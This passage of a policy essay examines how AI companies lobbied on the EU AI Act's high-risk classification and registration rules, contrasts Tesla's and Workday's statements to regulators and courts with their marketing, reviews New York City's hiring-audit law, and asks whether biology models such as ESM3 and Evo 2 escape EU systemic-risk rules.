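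Microsoft also asked lawmakers to drop the requirement to involve independent experts in developing and evaluating every foundation model. It had promised outside audits of its own most capable new models, but said the auditing market was too young for a general rule and that nobody had settled who counted as independent. These difficulties were real in 2023, but they were also reasons to phase the requirement in, or to apply it first to the most capable models, which Microsoft had already promised to have audited.

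Google (2023) recommended in an October paper that lawmakers regulate general-purpose AI only where it was deployed, or served as a component, in high-risk applications. It also proposed that the Commission separately write a code of practice with industry and AI experts. Since the list of high-risk applications covered areas such as hiring and education, no binding rules would have applied to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until somebody used it in one of those areas. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft instead argued that month for rules on "only the most capable category of models". That would have exempted most developers but still covered the models most likely to pose a catastrophic risk.

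### How providers came to classify their own systems

Many companies that sold products for particular uses also objected to the list of uses automatically classed as high-risk. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to class all employment AI as high-risk without looking at each case, and Snap objected to the same label for software that sorts people by biometric features. Uber had a point, because a list that covers every employment tool would treat a program that reformats application files the same as one that rejects applicants.

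The Council's December 2022 text was the first to exempt a system on the high-risk list if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to lead to a significant risk. It left the Commission to define "accessory" later. A month earlier, the *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) had asked lawmakers to keep AI out of the high-risk category if it was not core to a task and did not make final decisions. The letter credited this suggestion to the Czech government, which held the Council presidency at the time.

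In June 2023, Parliament chose a different test, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its product posed no such risk would have to notify the authorities. Microsoft supported the test but not the notification, arguing that authorities lacked the resources to handle the notices and that countries would interpret "significant" differently. It proposed that providers instead document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request. But an authority can only request documents about products it has heard of, and if it is short of staff, it has an even greater need for some way to find them.

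On 7 September 2023, AlgorithmWatch and 118 other organisations published a joint statement against the change. The version posted by Aszódi (2023), *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, said that lobbying by large technology companies and other industry groups had produced a rule that let a company "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. The organisations asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's automatic list. A draft of the statement published by Amnesty International (2023) predicted that countries would interpret the rule differently, that authorities would lack the resources to monitor self-assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic requirements. Four days after the joint statement, Microsoft made points close to the first two, but used them to argue against notifying authorities rather than against letting providers decide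 at all.

Later that month, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union described a compromise in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could assess its own product against three criteria and conclude that it was an exception. The provider would have to keep its assessment and produce it on request, as Microsoft had proposed. It would also have to register the product in a database, and authorities could make random checks and order corrections. According to the note, Parliament wanted to loosen the criteria further and give providers more flexibility, although campaigners generally found Parliament more receptive than the Council.

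Negotiators discussed the compromise on 2 and 3 October without reaching agreement, according to the Council of the European Union's next note of the same title. Parliament's own lawyers then criticised the compromise in a document dated 13 October, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. They wrote that it "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk. They said this appeared to conflict with the Act's general aim of addressing the harm high-risk systems can do.

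Parliament described this document as a "non-paper", an informal text for discussion, in its reply to a request for access, published as Schmalenberger (2023), *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*. Its Legal Service had not produced a formal opinion on the matter, so press and campaign accounts overstated the document's status by calling it a legal opinion. The document still shows that Parliament's lawyers saw the problem while there was time to fix it.

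The leading MEPs kept the exemptions but revised them. Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns* describes a version with four conditions, close to those now in Article 6(3). Under this version, systems that profile people stayed high-risk, authorities could fine providers for misclassifying a product, and the Commission could adjust the conditions. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported on 26 October that negotiators had agreed on the wording.

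Corporate Europe Observatory says the negotiators largely ignored the lawyers' criticism. That seems a little harsh, because the profiling rule removed providers' discretion over many of the most worrying products, and the fines gave providers a reason to be careful. But providers still made the first decision, and fines deter them only if authorities are likely to find their mistakes, so the database was an important part of the compromise.

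### The dispute over registration

If a provider judges that its listed system is not high-risk, Article 49(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires it to register itself and the system in an EU database before launch. Under Annex VIII, the entry must include the system's intended purpose, the Article 6(3) condition that the provider relies on, and a short summary of its reasons. Most entries are meant to be public.

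A vendor of software that summarises résumés might decide that its product is exempt because it only prepares for an assessment. Its reasoning would stay in its own files unless it had to register the product. A regulator could use the register to find every hiring product that relies on the same condition and ask a few of the vendors for their documents. A trade union could do the same search and complain about a product that seemed to be ranking people. The summary of reasons is the most important part of the entry, because a name and address would not show why the provider thinks its product is exempt.

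Two trade associations, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, asked the EU to end this duty. Dot Europe describes itself as the voice of the leading internet companies in Europe. The Commission agreed and included the change in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it proposed on 19 November 2025 (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*). The change would have left only the duty to document the reasoning and produce it on request, which is almost exactly what Microsoft had requested in September 2023.

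There is a case for abolishing registration. A company whose personnel software includes a spelling corrector has to file an entry saying that the high-risk rules don't apply to the corrector, and a large vendor may have dozens of such features. Regulators could also end up with a database full of trivial products. But each entry is short, and the provider has to write down the underlying assessment anyway, so the change would have saved providers fairly little work, and it would have removed the easiest way for an outsider to discover a bad assessment.

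Data protection authorities and 60 signatories of a joint appeal objected to the proposal. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which experts and organisations sent to lawmakers shortly before the trilogues, called the package "procedurally deeply flawed". Its signatories argued that the Commission had presented the amendments as technical changes but had gone far beyond that.

The governments and Parliament reached a deal with the Commission on 7 May 2026, and the regulation adopted in July kept the duty to register. The trade associations had persuaded the Commission, which drafts the law, but the governments and Parliament, which adopt it, refused the change. The Commission adjusted later in May, when it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) with a subsection on self-assessment, registration and monitoring.

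Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gave vendors of hiring and education products a more immediate benefit. The database is unlikely to contain many useful entries before then.

### How much the lobbying changed

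A comparison of some of the requests from 2022 and 2023 with the Act that lawmakers adopted in 2024 gives a mixed picture.

| Request | What the 2024 Act contains |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | No automatic status; it depends largely on intended purpose |
| No duties for general-purpose AI outside high-risk applications (Google) | Duties for general-purpose models whatever their use, and more for those with systemic risk |
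| A definition based on what the provider intends its model for (Microsoft) | A definition based on what the model can do |
| Writing job descriptions left out of the hiring category (OpenAI) | The list mentions placing targeted job advertisements, but not writing them |
| Hiring rules only for systems that make decisions (OpenAI) | Rules also cover systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, unless Article 6(3) exempts them |

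The companies' largest success was keeping general-purpose systems from being classed as high-risk by default. The Commission's original draft had not classed them as high-risk either, so the companies were defending that part of the draft against amendments. They were much less successful in opposing separate rules for models. Google's approach would have left the Act without its duties on systemic risk.

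Where the law does match a request, the request may not have caused it. Perrigo reported that Parliament had dropped the amendment on human-like text that OpenAI opposed. He quoted Sarah Chander of the European Digital Rights network, who said, "They got what they asked for." Leufer likewise thought that an exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The timing fits these claims, but other companies wanted similar things, and lawmakers had their own reasons to drop the amendment, since it overlapped with the Act's disclosure rules. No published record shows that an official changed a clause because of the white paper.

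National governments also had their own reasons to side with the companies. A government that wants a national AI champion may take the same position as Google without being lobbied. France wanted to protect its start-up Mistral AI, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, called the proposed rules on foundation models counterproductive. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of these models late in the trilogues, and that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting as a result.

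Industry's access is better documented. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with lobbyists, and Schyns calculated that 56 percent were with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. Microsoft had 14. Industry's share rose to two thirds in 2023. Senior Commission officials held 97 recorded meetings on AI that year, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

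These counts leave a lot out. In early 2023 most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and one parliamentary assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists preferred to meet the assistants, who did much of the drafting and did not have to report anything. Council diplomats did not have to declare lobby meetings either, although the first exemption for accessory systems appeared in the Council. Microsoft sent governments a position on a tiered system for foundation models on 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering one, which suggests that the companies were well informed.

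Campaign groups assembled much of this record. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls self-classification a "major win for Big Tech" in its reports and gives little space to the problems with the original list. The company documents it published are still the companies' own words, and Microsoft's 2023 paper and OpenAI's white paper are available at length. However, its report includes only short quotations from Google's July 2022 paper and Microsoft's letter to the Czech government, which may leave out qualifications.

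Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts to study the risk of capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers consider, as a channel for industry influence. Experts cited direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in ten. They worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others.

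The interviews record what informed people believed about Washington in 2024, so they can't establish what happened in Brussels. But they suggest that a list of successful amendments may miss the most important kind of influence. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", but the Commission had already built its 2021 draft on that principle. Schyns reports that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission while it was writing that draft, including for self-assessment of high-risk systems. Researchers would need records from before 2021 to find out whether the companies shaped the principle or merely agreed with it.

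## What companies tell regulators, courts and investors, and what audits find

A company risks little by overstating its case in a lobbying paper, but a court can punish a false answer given under oath, and shareholders can sue over a misleading filing. Comparing these formal statements with a company's marketing shows whether it gives everyone the same account of its product. The fullest public records concern Tesla's driving software and Workday's hiring software, which both companies described more modestly to officials than to customers.

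### Tesla's driving software

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit to test or deploy systems at Level 3 or above, but not Level 2 features. Companies testing the higher-level systems must also report crashes and the occasions when the software gives up control.

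In October 2020 Tesla began giving a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software to a limited number of employees and customers. The next month it told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to things including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a December letter that also covered Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driving feature, associate general counsel Eric Williams wrote, "Currently neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system," according to Carscoops.

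Tesla also told the DMV that the finished version of its city-driving feature would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". According to the correspondence quoted by Electrek, Tesla did not expect improvements to make the system responsible for the entire driving task. Features at Level 3 and above would come later and be developed and validated separately.

But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on an earnings call in January 2021 that he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human that year, according to The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved*. On 9 March, DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about such claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*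 (2021) quotes a memo in which an official wrote, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ."

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Musk was making a forecast and Williams was mostly describing the software as it stood. The memo is an official's note of a call, so it may not give Moore's exact words. But Tesla had told the DMV that even the finished city-driving feature would need a supervising driver, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast that the car would soon drive itself.

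From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV brought accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The department announced on 16 December, in the press release *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), that it had adopted the judge's conclusion. The judge had found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law, because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

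The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by changing how it used the word "autopilot" in its marketing. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The ruling came four and a half years after the advertisements began.

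The department faulted what Tesla told customers but did not find that Tesla had misled the department about the software. Tesla's modest description to the regulator was probably the accurate one. That description could become less informative as the software improves, because the SAE standard assigns a level based on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, not how well the software drives. A car that completed nearly every journey without help would still be at Level 2 if Tesla required someone to supervise it. The level depends heavily on a decision by the manufacturer, as a product's intended purpose does under the AI Act.

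Customers have had less success against Tesla than the DMV did. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court found no proof that every member of the class had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). It did not decide whether the statement was false. The drivers have asked the full court to restore the class (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). The ruling suggests that customers will find it harder to sue as a group when a company spreads its claims over many web pages and several years.

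### Workday's hiring software

Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare job applicants with a vacancy. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company for discrimination. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

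Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. American discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company can become an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants.

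Lin did not think it mattered that software performed the function. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. If Workday were right, she reasoned, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

Lin also tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor wasn't liable as an agent either, it appeared that nobody would be.

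Lin accepted a version of the general-tool claim for simpler software. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. This is close to Montgomery's comparison of AI to a wrench. In Lin's view, the comparison fails once software recommends some applicants and rejects others, whatever its maker calls it.

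At that stage Lin had to treat Mobley's allegations as true, so she did not find that Workday's tools reject anyone or discriminate. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. But in one allegation Mobley quoted Workday's own website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". "Dispositioning" a candidate generally means recording a final outcome, often a rejection.

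The difference between Workday's accounts became clearer in 2025, when Mobley asked to bring other applicants over forty into the case. Workday replied that none could join because it does not recommend applicants, reject them or "otherwise assess or predict" how well they would do a job. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin compared this claim with the company's other statements.

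Workday's website promised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" that would expand the pool of candidates. This is weaker evidence than it looks that Workday's software assesses applicants, because it could simply mean recommending jobs to people. Workday gave better evidence in its answers to the plaintiffs' questions, where it described a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, works out how far they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Producing that rating seems to require assessing the applicant.

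Workday seemed to mean that its software can't reject anyone unless the employer plays some part. Lin replied that software can participate in a decision without making it alone. She let the age claim go forward for people whom Workday's AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". The result had to be something other than a recommendation to hire, and it had to have either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. She excluded applicants whom an employer had filtered using only its own criteria, because Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

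The plaintiffs have not been able to see Workday's tests for bias. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Less than a month later, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". That may be true, and Workday is entitled to the privilege, but outsiders can give the tests little weight because they are not allowed to check them.

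Workday made that statement in response to another defeat. On 22 June Lin ruled that it must face claims under California law even from people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave, to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday still maintained that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening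 Tools* (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

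Workday has some good arguments about evidence. It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had enabled none. Workday says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If so, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that AI caused them. But the comparison can't show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they had obtained contains no ages.

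The vendor label therefore did not end the case early, but it may still help Workday. The company now argues that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. If Lin agrees, people who joined the case would have to sue separately, and few are likely to do so over one lost job application.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An applicant might still want to bring a claim against the vendor in the situation Lin imagined, where the employer knows nothing about the bias.

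### New York City's missing audits

Lawsuits show how a few companies classify their products, and New York City's Local Law 144 gives a wider view. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish the results and notify applicants. Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

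The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer could switch on a feature like Candidate Skills Match, tell recruiters to weigh the rating equally with experience and references, and reasonably conclude that the law doesn't require an audit. But if busy recruiters open only the applications rated "strong", the rating still determines who can get an interview.

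For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 published audits, or about 5 percent, and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, or use one in a way the rules don't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which is true.

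Some rough arithmetic shows how little the figure settles. The share of employers that publish an audit is

published = *u* × *c* × *p*,

where *u* is the share that use AI in hiring, *c* is the share of those users whom the law covers, and *p* is the share of covered employers that comply. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80 percent of American employers use AI tools in hiring. With *u* at 0.8, *c* × *p* must be about 0.06 to produce the 18 audits. If the law covers half of the users, only about 12 percent of them comply. If it covers just 6 percent, nearly all of them could be complying. The same count is consistent with widespread evasion and with a law that hardly applies to anyone.

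The published audits may also be unrepresentative, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which could be because the tools are fair or because employers with lower ratios didn't publish them.

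The New York State Comptroller, who had more access, tried to separate these explanations in an audit published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they didn't establish that the law covered each employer. The gap still suggests that weak checking explains at least some of the missing audits.

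The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. Complaints are a poor measure of how often problems occur, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Covered employers are supposed to notify applicants, but an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't post a notice.

### How many systems are hard to classify

New York's figures don't measure how often companies honestly don't know which category they are in. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study by the German organisation appliedAI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business while lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's law. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 percent, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere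 from 18 to 58 percent. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk.

appliedAI's finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it worked from drafts of the law and lawmakers later added the Article 6(3) exemptions. Its sample also doesn't represent all European businesses. But appliedAI had no product to defend and still found the classification of two systems in five unclear. Genuine doubt is often enough to explain why a vendor decides that a borderline system is exempt, although a firm that resolves every doubt in its own favour will have far fewer duties than the law intended. The EU's register of self-exempted systems could eventually provide a better count, along with the vendors' reasons.

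### Severe risks in securities filings

Driving and hiring software harm identifiable people, who can complain or sue. A model that might help someone start a pandemic has no victims until a lawsuit would come too late to do much good, so outsiders depend more on what the developer discloses beforehand. Listed companies have to disclose risks to their investors.

American securities rules require a company to describe its material risks in its annual report. The law also gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list almost anything that could go wrong, and a warning doesn't mean the company thinks the event is likely.

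Even with that allowance, the warnings can be compared with what the same companies told European lawmakers. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Microsoft warned that training methods could be flawed, datasets could be biased, and AI-generated content could be inaccurate or harmful. It also warned that developing or deploying AI poorly, whether by Microsoft or others, could harm individuals, customers or society. A year earlier, it had asked EU governments to limit a developer's duty to risks the developer had already identified.

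In July 2022 Google told the European Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Its parent company, Alphabet, warned in its annual report for 2023 that unintended uses or customisation of its AI tools could damage human rights, privacy and employment.

Both companies could evidently foresee broad kinds of harm from uses they hadn't chosen, which weakens the argument that a developer can do nothing about such harm until it knows the exact use. A developer could at least test for the kinds of harm it describes to shareholders. Neither company contradicted itself, though, because Google was arguing about a legal category, and a customer's misuse can lose a developer money and damage its reputation even if the customer is legally responsible.

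The warnings in annual reports describe ordinary harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, and contain no measurements. An investor trying to judge catastrophic risk would learn much more from a system card like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, if the company has published one.

The Tesla and Workday cases show how slowly the law can correct a disputed description, even when a permit system or decades of discrimination law already exist. Three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. A similar delay could matter far more for a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities, since newer models would probably have replaced it before anyone ruled on the label. The two cases don't show how often AI developers misclassify their most powerful models.

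Checking frontier developers should be easier in one respect. New York has far too many employers for officials to examine each one's hiring process, but only a few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. California could realistically examine every borderline case under SB 53 if those companies let it see their training records.

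## Biology models as a test of the narrow exemption

Biological AI models are a hard test for any law that exempts narrow models, because they cover a single subject, yet some researchers fear they could help someone cause a pandemic. These models learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design biological material. The research group Epoch AI found that their largest reported training runs used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Officials who checked only the few companies able to afford 10²⁶ operations would miss nearly everyone who builds biological models.

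### What protein and DNA models do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so developers can train a model on proteins much as they train a language model on text.

The company EvolutionaryScale announced its protein model ESM3 in 2024. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the developers converted the sequence, structure and function of billions of proteins into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them. A scientist can give ESM3 part of a protein and have the model fill in the rest.

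The developers tried this on fluorescent proteins, which make some jellyfish glow and which biologists use to see inside cells. They gave ESM3 a few structural features from the core of a natural fluorescent protein and tested 96 of its designs in the laboratory. One that differed greatly from any known protein glowed, though only one-fiftieth as brightly as natural ones. Starting from that design, ESM3 generated 96 more, including one about as bright as a natural fluorescent protein. That protein is 58 percent similar to its closest known relative. EvolutionaryScale estimates that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce that much difference.

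Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters that make up DNA. It can help predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences, including the entire genome of a very small virus.

The makers of these models advertise breadth. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 both "a tool for scientists" and "a frontier language model for the life sciences". In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, an executive at the chip company NVIDIA says that Evo 2 "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". If these models escape safety rules, it is because of how the law defines generality, not because their makers have played down their breadth.

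A model's breadth is the number of things it can do, and one of them may be enough to cause serious harm. A model that only predicted how easily a virus spreads would be narrow by any definition. Epoch AI considers such models particularly relevant to biosecurity because both defenders and attackers could use their predictions.

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) argues that a chatbot mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use, so more people might succeed at an attack. A biology model could in future make the worst attack or laboratory accident far more destructive. On this view, the specialised model could be more dangerous than the chatbot, though nobody has yet shown a biology model increasing the harm in this way.

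### How a dangerous model can fall outside the EU's rules

A biology model that doesn't count as general-purpose escapes the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that, as of May 2026, the Act did not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

Lawmakers probably didn't intend this. One of the Act's recitals gives biological weapons as an example of systemic risk and mentions models that lower the barriers to developing them. The code of practice for general-purpose models also covers biological risks. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The annex is limited evidence of intent, though, because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The drafters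 may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read DNA, not a model that reads only DNA.

ESM3 and Evo 2 both use enough computation to pass the first part of the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model. The largest ESM3 used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the threshold of 10²³. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. Counting each base pair as one token, the approximation used earlier gives

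6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Neither model makes images or video from text, so under that test their status depends on whether they "generate language".

### Whether a protein sequence is language

Hopkins argues that biological sequences count as language under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines require language but don't specify human language, and they mention "natural language" only in a non-exhaustive list of examples. Different combinations of amino acids produce different results in a protein, much as different combinations of words produce different meanings. NVIDIA has said that Evo 2 uses the "language of life", and EvolutionaryScale describes ESM3 as a language model, which also supports this reading.

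Qureshi and colleagues disagree with Hopkins' reading of this passage. They think the Commission meant human language, given its reasons for singling out language and its use of speech as an example. The guidelines also list models of physical systems among those usually outside the rules, and a protein model seems to fit that description. Qureshi and colleagues want the Act to cover ESM3, which gave them reason to prefer Hopkins' reading, but they still found it implausible.

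Their reading is more natural. If any rule-following string of symbols counted as language, a chess program that wrote out its moves would generate language too, but the Commission gives chess models as an example of what it excludes.

Another, better argument from Hopkins relies on the Commission's exception for models that fail the indicative test but can still competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict a protein's structure from its sequence, predict a sequence from a structure, and label a protein's function. It is unclear whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one, and AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify for the same reason. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose. In its own classification, Epoch AI lists both ESM3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose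 models.

This argument doesn't cover a model that performs only one dangerous task, so the virus-spread predictor would stay outside the rules on either reading.

The smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, is even harder to classify. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger ones only through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because a malicious user could most easily run it unobserved. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that figure is for the largest model. By the same approximation, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 12 trillion training tokens to reach even 10²³ FLOP, and they report 771 billion. The smallest version is therefore probably well below the threshold. The recital on models with at least a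 billion parameters suggests the opposite classification, as it did for the small language model discussed earlier.

Even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 and Evo 2 were general-purpose, their makers would not automatically have to meet the systemic-risk duties. ESM3 was trained with about a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Evo 2 with about a fifth. The Commission would have to designate each model individually, after finding that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That comparison is awkward because these models may design proteins better than any chatbot but can't hold a conversation.

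Lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't help much. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biology models more than compute does, perhaps even more so for the abilities that matter for misuse. A small model trained on unusually good pathogen data could be more worrying than a large one trained without it.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 now, on a broad reading of "generality", and then revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. They also describe an amendment to the AI Act that would let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. The amendment would take much longer, but it is the only change they propose to the Act or its guidelines that would clearly cover a single-task model.

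Another EU law may eventually cover some of the same issues. The Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would have an advisory group monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal in April. Monitoring by an advisory group is also much weaker than requiring developers to test their models.

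### How many biology models have safeguards

Developers might adopt safeguards even if the law doesn't require them. Epoch AI tried to find out how many do in a census commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Epoch's staff searched three sources of academic papers for biology models released since September 2024, which produced about 34,000 results. Language models screened the papers and extracted details of each AI model, leaving 1,196 models. The staff then examined the 72 they considered notable, for example because of their developers or because other researchers cited them often. They also checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard.

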